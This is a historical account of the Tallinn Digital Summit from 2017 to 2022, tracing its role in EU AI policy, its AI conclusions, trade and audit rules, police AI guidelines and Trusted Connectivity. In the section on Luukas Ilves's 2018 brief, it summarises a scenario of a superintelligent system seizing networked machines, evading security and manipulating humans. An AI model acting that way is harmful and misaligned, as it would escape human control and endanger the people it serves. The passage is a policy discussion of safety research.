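# The Tallinn Digital Summit and its discussions of AI governance, 2017 to 2026

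## The 2017 summit of EU leaders and the European approach to AI

The Tallinn Digital Summit is a meeting on digital policy that the prime minister of Estonia hosts in the capital. It began on 29 September 2017 as an informal gathering of European Union leaders, and from 2018 it became a conference for digitally advanced governments, companies and researchers. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a Tallinn think-tank, now organises it with three Estonian ministries and the Government Office. There were nine editions between 2017 and 2026, with none in 2020, and artificial intelligence (AI) was a main theme of four of them. The dates and themes below come from the history on the summit's website and, for the 2026 theme, from its *Practical info* page.

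| Year | Dates | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 September | The digital future of government, economy and society in the EU |
| 2018 | 15–16 October | AI and free-moving data |
| 2019 | 16–17 September | Benefits and risks of AI |
| 2021 | 6–7 September | Trusted Connectivity |
| 2022 | 10–11 October | Trusted Connectivity through Trusted Partnerships |
| 2023 | 5 September | Democracy and Technology |
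| 2024 | 19–20 November | Securing the Digital Tomorrow |
| 2025 | 9–10 October | Collectively at the Crossroads: Towards Secure and Resilient AI Futures |
| 2026 | 5–6 November | How to Thrive in the Agentic Era? Competitiveness. Security. Efficiency. |

### Why Estonia chose the subject

From July to December 2017 Estonia held the presidency of the Council of the EU, a six-month turn in which one member state chairs the meetings of national ministers. The country in the chair can promote a subject it cares about, and Estonia's was digital government. In *Estonia, the land of digital natives*, Kaja Kallas, later prime minister, dates the digital state of this country of 1.3 million people to 2000, when the government began creating digital identities together with the banks. The other main component is X-Road, the system through which Estonian public and private databases exchange data securely.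 An office that needs a fact about a citizen can fetch it from the database that already holds it, so the citizen does not have to supply it again.

President Kersti Kaljulaid described this arrangement to the visiting leaders in a speech that Mikkor (2017) published as *President Kaljulaid at the Tallinn Digital Summit*. The speech does not mention AI or refer to X-Road by name. The law gives digital transactions the same standing as paper ones. Everyone has a digital identity, created when a doctor registers their birth. Government and business offer their services over the same platform, and citizens can see who has looked at their data. But the system worked badly across borders, and Kaljulaid complained that even countries with a digital ID could not help their people sign and trade online in another member state.

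EU law protects the free movement of people, goods, services and capital. In February 2017 the Estonian prime minister proposed adding data to the list, so that it could cross borders without unjustified national barriers (The Next Web, 2017). The Irish Times' *Estonians look to push Europe into being a real digital leader* called the presidency's use of its digital reputation astute branding, and predicted that the hosts would want leaders to back a "Tallinn Agenda".

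Most of the people Estonia invited were members of the European Council, but the meeting was not a formal meeting of that body. The European Council consists of the EU heads of state and government, its own president and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Article 15 of the treaty, in the consolidated text published by the European Union (2016), it sets the Union's general political directions and has no legislative function. It acts mainly through written conclusions. In *European Council Conclusions*, Cloos (2022) attributes their weight to the fact that they are issued by the most powerful representatives of the member states and the Commission president.

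The leaders in Tallinn had no such text to negotiate. The journalist Peter Teffer reported in *Estonia sees digital summit as success in itself* that the plan was for a press briefing on the day and an Estonian summary some weeks later. Such a summary is a host's conclusions, written in the host's own name and not signed by the participating governments, whereas a declaration is adopted or signed by those governments. The summit is easy to confuse with the ministerial declaration on e-government that all EU and European Free Trade Association countries signed in Tallinn on 6 October 2017.

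### The meeting of 29 September 2017

The leaders arrived on Thursday 28 September for an informal dinner on the future of Europe, which the European Council president, Donald Tusk, chaired. Friday was set aside for digital policy. Klen Jaarats, the Estonian prime minister's director for EU affairs, told Teffer that the aim was a shared understanding of where Europe should be by 2025. The presidency wanted to avoid discussing the individual draft laws then before the Council.

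Agence Europe's *Informal European Summit in Tallinn with Theresa May* outlined the summit's two working sessions beforehand. The morning session covered government, trust and cybersecurity, and opened with a talk by Jarno Limnell, a professor of cybersecurity at Aalto University in Finland. The afternoon session covered the economy and society. Its guest speaker was James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, who had recently co-written a study linking over 60 million full-time jobs in Europe's five largest economies to activities that machines could take over.

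Twenty-five member states sent their leaders, according to The Baltic Times' *Chief organizers consider EU Digital Summit successful* (2017). The leaders of Spain, Portugal and Cyprus were absent; the Spanish prime minister stayed at home because of the Catalan referendum on 1 October. The organisers' later history nonetheless describes a summit of the heads of all 28 member states. The newspaper also counts 28 leaders, but its total includes the presidents of the European Council, the Commission and the European Parliament. The organisers may have misremembered that total, or used "28" as shorthand for the EU as it then was.

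AI had a modest place in the discussion. The German government's account listed it under other topics, along with changes in working life, education and the taxation of internet companies. The European Commission's *Tallinn Digital Summit* (2017) collection includes factsheets on the single market, taxation, cybersecurity and digital skills. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had called earlier that week for a European innovation agency and more spending on research in fields such as AI. Jüri Ratas, the Estonian prime minister, told the press on Friday evening that Europe needed to invest in several areas, naming AI and supercomputing after 5G networks, research and industry (ERR News' *Ratas after Digital Summit*).

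The leaders argued about tax. The Estonian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2017) had not put specific tax proposals on the agenda, but France, Germany, Italy and Spain had written a joint paper urging a levy on the turnover of internet companies. A company can move its profits to a low-tax country more easily than its sales. Agence Europe's *Digital summit disrupted by question of taxing web giants* reported that the subject came up on both days, while online government, Estonia's speciality, got little time. Ten states had backed the idea earlier in September. The French presidency now counted 19 supporters, without naming them, and Agence Europe counted eight opponents, with the Netherlands undecided. Leo Varadkar of Ireland said that more taxes would not produce a European Google or Facebook. Xavier Bettel of Luxembourg wanted agreement first in the Organisation for Economic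 Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that was working on global tax rules.

Bettel also asked for telecommunications ministers to meet before their scheduled session on 4 December, to speed up the pending digital laws. Macron supported him, and the ministers met on 24 October. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2017) records that their debate built on the leaders' discussions in Tallinn. On AI, it records only that some ministers saw a need to monitor developments.

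### From Ratas's conclusions to the Commission's AI strategy

Ratas published his conclusions on 6 October, after receiving feedback, as The Baltic Times' *Conclusions of Tallinn Digital Summit include creating a digital continent* (2017) reported. The full text is in the Council of the European Union's *Tallinn Digital Summit (29 September 2017)* (2017), a note that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations. It follows the two working sessions and covers topics including cybersecurity leadership by 2025, fibre and 5G networks by the same year, digital skills, and fair access to online platforms. Ratas committed Europe to taxing digital profits where companies create the value, but left the method for further discussion. Agence Europe's *Estonia publishes conclusions document for Tallinn Digital Summit* noted that he had not dwelt on the quarrel.

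Ratas mentioned AI twice in the text. He wrote that industry should take up the latest technologies faster, and gave AI, big data processing and blockchain as examples. He also wanted the EU to have the world's best framework for accessing and reusing data, including to build AI, while keeping "a high level of ethics, data and intellectual property protection and digital rights". Other passages relate to AI indirectly, such as those on high-performance computing and on training for work that machines are likely to take over. Ratas did not ask for an AI strategy or AI legislation.

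On 19 October 2017, EU leaders invited the Commission to put forward "a European approach to artificial intelligence by early 2018" (European Council, 2017). The digital chapter of their conclusions begins with the Tallinn summit, which they said had sent "a strong message". The leaders did not adopt Ratas's conclusions from the summit, but said these "provide an excellent basis for further work at all levels". The request on AI appears in the eighth of nine points on what a digital Europe needs, which also calls for a sense of urgency about emerging trends such as AI and blockchain.

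In the same point, the leaders asked for "a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards", which is close enough to Ratas's phrase to suggest that the drafters worked from it. They left out intellectual property and applied the condition to emerging technologies in general, where Ratas had applied it to the reuse of data. His text contains nothing like the invitation to the Commission. The leaders also adopted only part of what Estonia wanted on data. They set a June 2018 deadline for agreeing a law on the free flow of non-personal data, but still wrote of the EU's "four freedoms" and did not add data as a fifth.

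Officials at first read the invitation as a call for legislation. The *Follow-up note to the European Council meeting of 19-20 October 2017* (2017) forecasts public consultations, an impact assessment and a legislative proposal on AI and blockchain by early 2018. On 25 April 2018, the European Commission instead published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a communication, or policy paper without legal force. It aimed to raise total public and private investment in AI to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, prepare workers and schools for change, and secure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". It also promised draft ethics guidelines within the year, a review of liability rules and a coordinated plan with the member states.

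The Commission listed the origins of the initiative in that paper. It cited its own May 2017 review of digital single market policy, which had already stressed the importance of a leading position in AI, and quoted the European Council's October invitation. It also mentioned recommendations on robotics from the European Parliament and an opinion on AI from the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body. The summit is not on this list, and the word "Tallinn" appears only in a footnote about the e-government declaration.

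There were other signs of earlier interest besides the May review. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019) trace the policy back to the Commission's industrial strategy, which singled out AI as a tool for modernising industry. The strategy dates from 13 September 2017, sixteen days before the leaders met in Tallinn. EU research programmes had funded AI work since 2004, focusing mainly on robotics.

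Outside pressure was at least as strong. In its April paper, the Commission cited the American AI strategy of 2016 and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and noted that Japan and Canada also had strategies. The G7 had been discussing AI since Japan raised it in 2016. Private investment in AI in 2016 was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Within the EU, France presented a national strategy in March 2018, and Finland already had one. On 10 April, two weeks before the Commission published its paper, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. It therefore seems very likely that the Commission would have produced some kind of AI strategy around this time even without the Tallinn summit.

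One official text, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), credits the summit by name. Published in December 2018, it says AI had been high on the Council's agenda "since the Digital Summit organised by the Estonian Presidency in September 2017" and presents the April strategy as serving that agenda. Since the Commission wrote both papers, this is real evidence that the Council's interest dates from Tallinn, but it doesn't show who thought of asking for an AI strategy. Other EU texts give a later starting point. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency note for the lunch debate on artificial intelligence* (2018), which Bulgaria wrote when it held the presidency, goes back to the European Council of October 2017.

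The link between the European Council's invitation and the Commission's work on AI is firm, since the Commission cited the invitation. The link between Ratas's conclusions and the invitation rests on the invitation following only 13 days later, the praise for his text and a borrowed phrase. These documents don't show which person or government proposed the sentence on AI. Estonia is a possible source, but so is France, whose president had just been calling for AI research funding. At most, one can fairly claim that Tallinn made room for a long digital chapter in the October conclusions, which included the AI request.

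### Contemporary criticism and the Estonian reply

Many observers at the time thought little had happened at the summit. Mathias Koch, in *Importance acknowledged, but no concrete answers*, written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, thought digitisation had been a marginal issue in Tallinn next to the recent speeches on Europe's future by Macron, Theresa May and the Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker. The Week's *Future of Europe dominates Estonia summit* collected similar opinions from the press, with Brexit, Catalonia and a weakened Angela Merkel as the distractions. Théo Boucart was more positive in *Connecting digital technology to “European renewal” in Tallinn*. He thought the digital theme had survived competition from other topics, but he still wanted more than declarations of intent.

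The Estonians answered that the point was to get the leaders to discuss digital policy. Jaarats told Teffer that merely holding the summit was, in a way, "already a success". A presidency source told Agence Europe that the subject deserved as much attention as the future of the eurozone. Both spoke before the meeting, and by their standard any well-attended summit would have succeeded.

A stronger argument for the summit is that leaders could help unblock stalled digital legislation. Juncker told them that legislation was finished in only six of the 24 digital areas where his Commission had proposed it. In 2016, leaders had agreed to coordinate more closely on radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks need, but a year later there had been no progress because some ministers were vetoing it. Prime ministers can overrule their ministers if they know about the problem and care about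 it. The European Council said in October that it would take up digital questions that the Council of ministers could not settle, and the extra ministerial meeting followed within days. This was a plausible use of a day of leaders' time for laws that had already been proposed, but there was no stalled AI law for them to unblock.

On the evening of the summit, Ratas conceded that the member states' visions of a digital Europe were still very different. He was more confident a year later. In *Prime Minister Ratas opening speech at Tallinn Digital Summit 2018*, Ratas (2018) recalled that the EU's leaders had met in the same building, and said that Europe had since made a big step in investment, trade and AI. The whole 2018 conference was about AI and the free movement of data.

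## Two summits on artificial intelligence, 2018 and 2019

### A forum of like-minded governments

Estonia no longer held the Council presidency when the second summit met in Tallinn on 15 and 16 October 2018, and the guest list was different. Delegations came from 15 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to *Responsible, Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think-tank that took part. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, attended as the Commission's vice-president for the digital single market. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Vice-President Ansip in Tallinn for the Digital Summit* (2018) quoted him as saying that the EU had agreed more than two-thirds of the Commission's digital proposals, up from six of 24 a year before. The coordinated plan that was to follow the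 Commission's April AI strategy was still in preparation.

In his opening speech Ratas said he wanted a wider group of countries because none could solve the problems of data and AI alone, and the answer had to be global, "led by countries that care about the free world". A year later, according to The Baltic Course's *Estonia* (2019), he called the summit a cooperation platform for digitally advanced and like-minded countries that shape policy and law together. The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM at Tallinn Digital Summit* (2019) reported delegations from 14 EU states and from Canada, Singapore, Japan, New Zealand and Australia. The Baltic Course expected 15 European countries. The extra one may have been Norway, which is outside the EU and whose digitalisation minister met Ratas the day before.

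### The organisers' 17 conclusions of 2018

After the 2018 meeting the Tallinn Digital Summit (2018) published 17 conclusions "as drawn by the Summit organisers". These were again host's conclusions.

Four of them deal with trust and human oversight. The organisers thought that AI would fulfil its promise only if the public had confidence in it, and that governments should be able to explain its benefits even where nobody could explain how a system worked technically. They called AI "still quite incompetent" and blamed much of its unethical use on blind trust, but they also allowed that it might become too competent and manipulate people's emotions or carry out cyberattacks that nobody could stop. In either case, they wanted humans to keep a part in AI-based services. To deal with risk, they advised starting with small experiments right away and moving on to sensitive areas with more confidence.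 A small trial can show that a system sends citizens' enquiries to the wrong office, but it shows much less about the risk of cyberattacks, which no system in a small trial in 2018 could have attempted.

The organisers asked for common privacy and security standards for data, enough good-quality input data, and protection against tampering. They said governments should prefer open AI systems that work with one another. The technical set-up should make external audits easier, and people whom an AI system might affect should be able to see its data and how it reaches its results. Smaller firms needed data, computing power, investment and talent, because global companies were already training their algorithms on data from around the world. The organisers also wanted governments to open public datasets to private developers for uses such as driverless vehicles, medical diagnosis and farming.

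Most governments relied heavily on outside contractors for AI, and the organisers urged them to learn enough to order and build services themselves. They noted that in most scenarios AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, after a disruptive transition. They wrote that somebody needed to work out how to retrain people on a large scale, but they proposed no method. They also acknowledged that governments knew very little about one another's experiments. They suggested bilateral, regional and international groups to work on safety, bias and explainability (the ability to find out why a system gave the answer it did).

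Seven of the 17 conclusions concern trade. The organisers argued that a privacy law decides who may take data out of a country but cannot secure the use of data from other countries, whereas trade agreements can. They pointed to recent examples such as the new agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and suggested that the EU revisit its own digital rules in its talks with Indonesia, Australia and New Zealand. If the World Trade Organization (WTO) made too little progress on e-commerce, they expected countries to turn to bilateral and regional deals. The emphasis suited the host. According to ERR News' *Opportunities presented by AI, data economy must be put to good use* (2018), Ratas repeated at a separate meeting of delegation heads that the free flow of data should be a fifth fundamental right for Europeans.

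### The Centre for Public Impact's action plan

In 2018, Ratas thanked four "knowledge partners": the Lisbon Council, the McKinsey Global Institute, the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think-tank on trade, and the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that advises governments. At the summit, the Centre for Public Impact launched *How to make AI work in government and for people* (2018), a report arguing that AI in government needs legitimacy, meaning the deep support a government must have to achieve anything for the public. In *AI* (2018), written for a public finance magazine, Rensch quoted Danny Buerkli, the centre's programme director, complaining that people heard "either hype or horror – but never the reality".

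*How governments can secure legitimacy for their AI systems* (2018) summarises the Centre for Public Impact's five-step plan. Governments should first find out what a system's users need, whether citizens or front-line staff, and ideally design it with the staff. They should give AI narrow tasks, such as directing an enquiry to the right place, and expect it to change jobs more often than replace them. They should also teach civil servants and the public about AI. Because data, technology and laws keep changing, they should plan for maintenance from the start. Finally, they should invite outsiders to examine their systems, down to the low-level code.

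The centre had evidence of public unease from a Boston Consulting Group survey of over 13,000 internet users in 30 countries, in which about 30% were strongly concerned about unresolved ethical issues. Its case studies included two uses it considered sensitive. Police in Durham, England, were trialling a tool to help custody officers decide what to do with offenders, and social workers in Allegheny County in the United States used a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call to a child protection hotline.

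The summit's organisers borrowed from this work almost word for word. The centre had written that infrastructure must promote transparency so that citizens can see the data and reasoning of AI systems that may affect their lives. The organisers' conclusion on audits repeats that sentence with small changes, and their conclusion on legitimacy repeats the centre's opening claim. The trade conclusions may have a similar origin, since ECIPE's director, Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, gave the delegation heads a presentation on data trade. The 17 conclusions are therefore weak evidence of what the governments thought.

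### Audits and trade rules

If the organisers did draw on several partners, that would help explain why two of their conclusions are hard to reconcile. They call for external audits and for citizens' access to an AI system's data and reasoning, but also for trade agreements that stop governments from discriminating arbitrarily against foreign suppliers. Their examples of such discrimination include demands "without legitimate justifications" to disclose algorithms or source code. An auditor investigating why a system turns down more loan applicants from one ethnic group may need that disclosure.

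In principle, the phrase about justification reconciles them. A country that requires every supplier, domestic or foreign, to open its system to a check for bias is not discriminating arbitrarily, and it has a good reason for the requirement. Public services are the easiest case, because a government that buys a system can write the auditors' access into the contract. But the organisers did not define a legitimate justification or say who would judge it. In a trade dispute, an arbitration panel would normally judge it, and the government would have to defend its audit law to the panel. Access for all citizens would be harder to defend than access for a regulator, who can keep a company's secrets.

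In December 2018, Koene (2018) warned in *Some implications of WTO ecommerce proposals restricting access to algorithms* that some proposals at the WTO would limit regulators' and experts' ability to check algorithms for bias. Irion (2021), in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, studied the EU's position in the WTO e-commerce talks for the federation of German consumer organisations. The EU supported a clause that would forbid countries to require access to source code, with some exceptions. Irion concluded that a law on AI audits would breach the clause even if the auditors only compared a system's inputs with its outputs and never read the code. Such a law would be allowed only if it met the conditions for an exception under the WTO's agreement on services.

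That clause was stricter than the Tallinn wording because it covered all demands for source code, not just discriminatory ones. Under both, though, a government has to justify an audit as an exception, and a cautious government might write a weaker law to avoid the dispute. The phrase "legitimate justification" reconciles the two conclusions only if trade negotiators state explicitly that it covers audits.

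The EU has since settled the matter in its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and which takes effect in stages. Article 74 lets the national authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems see the documentation and the training and testing data, as far as their work requires it. They can demand source code only with a reasoned request, when they need it to judge whether a system complies and checks of the data and documentation have not been enough. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code, to evaluate them. Article 86 entitles people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not to the training data or the code.

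### Luukas Ilves's brief and the kratt

The Lisbon Council contributed a briefing note on AI safety, Ilves (2018), in *Responsible, Safe and Secure AI*. Luukas Ilves, the think tank's deputy director, presented it to the delegations in an afternoon plenary. He later worked on the idea of the agentic state.

Ilves introduced foreign readers to the kratt, a creature of Estonian folklore. A peasant built it from hay or old household tools and gave the devil three drops of blood to bring it to life. It fetched and stole for its master, tended to misunderstand instructions, and became dangerous when it had nothing to do. A master who no longer needed his kratt gave it impossible tasks until it caught fire. Estonian officials use the word for AI systems. The Estonian Government's *Prime minister* (2018) announced a strategy on where kratts would be most useful. Ratas also told the summit that Estonia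 was writing a "KRATT law" on relations between humans and algorithms. Ilves described the planned law as giving robots limited legal agency and clarifying what their owners, operators and makers were liable for. He compared this to the liability of pet owners.

An AI system, like a kratt, can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. Ilves described an algorithm meant to recognise tanks in photographs. It learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because all the pictures with tanks showed cloudy days and all the others sunny ones. He gave no source for this often-repeated story, which may be apocryphal. His other example is well documented. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within 16 hours after users taught it racist language.

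His list of safeguards has seven items:

- Tell people where algorithms or AI play a part in decisions.
- Give public authorities and watchdogs access to data, including training data and data on a system's results.
- Explain how a system works in terms that lawyers, ethicists and users understand, and design it so that people use it in a well-informed way.
- Let people correct the data about them, seek redress and have a human review the decision.
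- Begin in a sandbox, a restricted setting with extra safety measures, and use a system only in the kinds of environment where its developers have trained and tested it.
- Assess the impact of a system, as EU data protection law already requires for some uses of personal data.
- Design autonomous systems to behave consistently and predictably.

Ilves warned that these measures take effort and money, and that lawmakers should think carefully about when to make them compulsory. His model was self-driving cars, which companies tested first on closed sites and then on certain roads with a human driver present. In a footnote, however, he wrote that Arizona had attracted companies with laxer testing rules and was the site of a recent fatal accident, which is an argument for compulsion.

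He was cautious about whether AI threatens humanity as a whole. He described how a system more intelligent than people could take control of networked machines, get round computer security and manipulate humans, either because it saw them as a threat or because its goals had nothing to do with their welfare. He wrote in 2018 that most AI researchers dismissed this as science fiction, but that even sceptics agreed nobody could rule it out. He thought the scenarios useful even if sensationalist, because they draw attention to people's dependence on automated systems, which a hacker or a hostile state could also turn against them. He listed research on making robots grasp the intent behind a command, on fixing certain goals so that nobody can rewrite them, and on stopping a system that is out of control. He suggested that teaching machines to increase human control might be more productive.

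Ilves opposed outright bans, including a ban on autonomous weapons. He argued that inspectors can look for the large installations that nuclear or chemical weapons require, but a weapon's autonomy lies in its code, which its owner can hide or change. Civilian robots are also easy to arm, and a ban would leave autonomous weapons in the hands of people without scruples. He thought the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and follow the laws of war faithfully, but admitted that they might make it easier to start a war. He discussed limits instead: using such weapons only where armies have tested them, reserving certain decisions for humans, publishing stricter rules of engagement, and reviewing afterwards how a weapon behaved. His argument about inspection also counts against most of these limits, since they depend on code that outsiders cannot easily check.

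The note ends with five areas of work. The first is collaboration between governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and Ilves asked for particular efforts to include China and countries outside the rich world. That was at odds with the like-minded forum Ratas was building, and no Chinese delegation is on the list for 2019. The second is to let development continue while dealing with specific risks. The third, awareness and transparency, covers standards, certificates, thorough testing and observatories to monitor AI. The fourth is responsibility, because he feared that programmers, owners and users would all escape blame for accidents unless the law made clear which humans were answerable. The fifth is public investment in safe AI, including kill switches and tools that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He thought competition would leave such work underfunded.

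### The 2019 summit

The third summit, on 16 and 17 September 2019, was again about AI but focused more on particular uses of it. It began with a public lecture at the Tallinn University of Technology, for which more than 250 people registered, according to the Tallinn Digital Summit's *Top AI experts give a public lecture at TalTech* (2019). The speakers were Joanna Bryson, an expert on AI ethics at the University of Bath; Stephen Hsu, a physicist and senior vice-president for research at Michigan State University; and Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan researcher at the World Wide Web Foundation. Their subjects included ethics, gene technology and democratic processes. Hsu announced in a blog post, *London and Tallinn* (2019), that he would speak about AI and health at the summit.

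On the main day, the delegations met experts in six workshops. Liina Areng, the summit's main organiser, said their subjects included health policy, the law, smart cities and democratic processes. The summit had 12 sessions in all, with over 40 speakers and more than 200 experts from 23 countries, and its topics also included law enforcement (Tallinn Digital Summit, 2019).

Ratas told the delegation heads that much of the talk about AI was theoretical, and that states with similar principles should establish common rules for its use. "AI governance must be swift," he said, and governments should try ideas out as well as discuss them. But he conceded that governments were still testing what a common framework would mean in practice. Estonia's public sector had about twenty AI systems at the time. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, has since put the number of such uses at over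 220.

His opening speech, which the Tallinn Digital Summit (2019) published, was less impatient. He said that Estonians own their personal data and should control its use, but that the ethics of data had turned out "much more complex than it initially seems" as the state automated its services and tried to act before citizens asked. He thought changing attitudes would take much longer than launching a new service, which is a reason to doubt that governments could agree on common rules as fast as he hoped.

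### The guidelines on police use of AI

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) were among the 2019 summit's partners and led a session on law enforcement. UNICRI's *Tallinn Digital Summit* (2019) describes a panel that included an adviser from the Oslo police, a researcher from Germany's security technology office, and Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who had coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI. Representatives of the Dutch, German, Danish and Irish governments joined them. The participants discussed fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. They were concerned that if people did not see police use of AI as lawful and trustworthy, it could undermine the presumption of innocence, the right not to incriminate oneself and the standard of proof in criminal trials.

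The two organisations also presented a plan for universal guidelines on AI in policing, and UNICRI reported that the summit "welcomed" it. They had first proposed the guidelines in July 2019, at their own meeting in Singapore. INTERPOL (2022) described that proposal as a practical toolkit for police forces and traced the cooperation behind it to an earlier Singapore meeting in July 2018. In this account, the Tallinn summit fell between the organisations' second and third joint meetings. INTERPOL credited the toolkit's first framework to the third meeting, held online in November 2020, and to an expert workshop just before it. A core group from police forces, universities and industry worked on the text through 2021, and invited organisations commented on its treatment of human rights in November 2021.

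INTERPOL and UNICRI published the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* in Singapore on 8 June 2023 (INTERPOL, 2023). It explains how to develop and use AI in police work while respecting human rights, and UNICRI acknowledged the EU's financial support for it. The two bodies later released a revised version with seven resources and a user guide, according to Security on Screen's *Revised INTERPOL toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*. The idea, the partnership and the drafting therefore all came from outside the summit. Governments heard from the two bodies in Tallinn at an early stage, and perhaps encouraged them, but neither body attributed any of the toolkit's content to the discussion there.

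## Connectivity, democracy and security, 2021 to 2024

### The idea of Trusted Connectivity

The fourth summit met in September 2021, after a year without one. Kaja Kallas was now prime minister, and the main subject was infrastructure. Kallas linked this choice to the pandemic, saying lockdowns had shown how much people depend on their connections, which "can only be built on trust" (The Baltic Times' *Tallinn Digital Summit to be held in Estonia next week* (2021)). A notice on a European Commission platform for business clusters listed three pillars, none of which was AI: attracting private money to large cross-border projects, helping governments build cheaper and better digital services, and discussing a minimum level of public spending on cybersecurity.

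The theme was Trusted Connectivity, the idea that democracies should build digital and physical links with partners and suppliers that meet shared standards. *Trusted Connectivity*, a short paper by the Estonian government for its partners, defines connectivity as the infrastructure that connects the world, from data and telecommunications networks to bridges, ports, railways and roads. It defines trust as public confidence that the technology performs as advertised, and confidence in the political and legal systems that govern its use. Under the framework, democratic governments and their companies would give technical, legal and political assurances when they build or invest in infrastructure.

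Kaush Arha, who had worked on infrastructure at USAID, the American development agency, developed the concept. He explained the two kinds of assurance in *Trusted connectivity*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think-tank in Washington. International 5G standards provide technical assurance because they give people confidence that the equipment is safe to use. He illustrated legal assurance by comparing the United States with China. After a terrorist attack in California in 2015, the FBI needed a court order to make Apple open an attacker's iPhone, whereas China's 2017 intelligence law obliges every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese network supplier could therefore meet every technical standard without providing legal assurance.

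Arha wrote that he had refined the idea with American and allied officials, including the Estonians, who then adopted it for the summit. The Atlantic Council held two public events on it before the summit. At the first, on 30 June 2021, President Kersti Kaljulaid appeared with Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. In the Atlantic Council's *Estonian president*, Kaljulaid gives the example of the delivery robots on Estonian streets, which must give way to cars at crossings and which a hostile state could misuse if it controlled the technology. Two weeks later Arha moderated a discussion between Kallas, Congressman Ro Khanna and Peter Harrell of the US National Security Council, according to the transcript in the Atlantic Council's *Estonian Prime Minister H.E. Kaja Kallas on securing digital infrastructure* (2021).

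### The Tallinn Consensus and its reception

The Tallinn Digital Summit's *The Tallinn Consensus on Trusted Connectivity* (2021), the organisers' statement of the outcome, called on democracies to form partnerships with one another and with emerging economies, and to make their financing schemes compatible so that they could fund projects jointly. It also called for better publicity for existing investments and a brand to certify good projects. Kallas said the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was already developing such a tool, the Blue Dot Network (Estonian government's *Kallas at Tallinn Digital Summit* (2021)).

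Estonia called the Consensus "a political declaration", but it has no signatories. The organisers attached quotations from eight speakers and presented these as its basis, so it is in effect the host's conclusions. Some of the quotations support it rather weakly. Scott Morrison, the Australian prime minister, said the theme was already a foundation of his country's digital strategy. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, mentioned Trusted Connectivity alongside the Blue Dot Network and Build Back Better World, a G7 infrastructure plan from June 2021. For her, the point was to certify investments against shared standards, whatever the label. The only mention of AI is by Valdis Dombrovskis of the European Commission, who lists trustworthy AI among the things the digital transition should respect.

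The organisers named five international meetings due before the end of 2021 that should adopt or refine the framework. The first was the new EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which met in Pittsburgh on 29 September. The organisers hoped it would speed up a transatlantic Trusted Connectivity agreement. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides promised to promote "secure and sustainable" digital connectivity and told a working group to explore development finance for it in other countries. They announced outcomes in five areas, including AI, where they committed themselves to trustworthy systems that respect human rights, but they did not announce a connectivity agreement. In December 2022 the council announced support for projects in Jamaica and Kenya with "trusted suppliers" (U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint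 Statement* (2022)). This is close to Estonia's idea, but the US and the EU had been wary of Chinese network equipment well before the summit.

The organisers also asked the European Council of October 2021 to make Trusted Connectivity the "brand name" of the EU's connectivity policy. On 1 December the European Commission presented that policy under a different name in *The Global Gateway* (2021), which aimed to mobilise up to €300 billion of infrastructure investment between 2021 and 2027. Much of the plan resembles the Estonian proposal, including the emphasis on democratic values, high standards and private capital. The phrase "trusted connectivity" appears once, in a paragraph on security. But the Commission said the plan built on its 2018 strategy for links with Asia and on partnerships with Japan and India, among other things, and did not mention the summit.

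Ten months later, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, and Kallas gave Estonia more credit. In *How the EU's Global Gateway will Lead us*, they wrote that Global Gateway embodied trusted connectivity, an approach Estonia had "championed much earlier than many others". They published this for von der Leyen's visit to the 2022 summit, when compliments to the host were to be expected, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission had designed the plan. *The European toolbox on international digital connectivity* (Karaki, Muscat and Teevan, 2026) still uses the term "trusted connectivity" for the EU's agenda under Global Gateway. Estonia helped bring the term into EU usage but did not get the brand it had asked for.

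### The war in Ukraine and the 2022 summit

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. The organisers kept Trusted Connectivity for the October summit and added "through Trusted Partnerships". Russian gas was now an example of the risks of dependence that every European government understood. In *2022 Speech at the Tallinn Digital Summit*, von der Leyen (2022) said Russia was trying to use "our interconnections as a weapon against us". Kallas said economic security now came before economic efficiency (Tallinn Digital Summit). In their joint article, she and von der Leyen admitted that this might cost more and asked whether Europeans were willing to pay "a premium for trust".

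The rebuilding of Ukraine became a main subject. According to the Tallinn Digital Summit's *trusted connectivity is the key to the reconstruction of Ukraine*, Valeriya Ionan, a Ukrainian deputy minister, presented the digital tools her country was using against Russia and offered to share its experience. Ministers from 15 countries attended, with guests from more than 30. The American speakers included Neuberger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Chris Burns, a USAID official, joined a panel on digital infrastructure (GovStack's *Tallinn Digital Summit 2022* (2022)). The Tallinn Digital Summit's *This year's TDS will focus on delivering trusted connectivity through trusted partnerships* lists AI among the topics, along with international standards and satellites.

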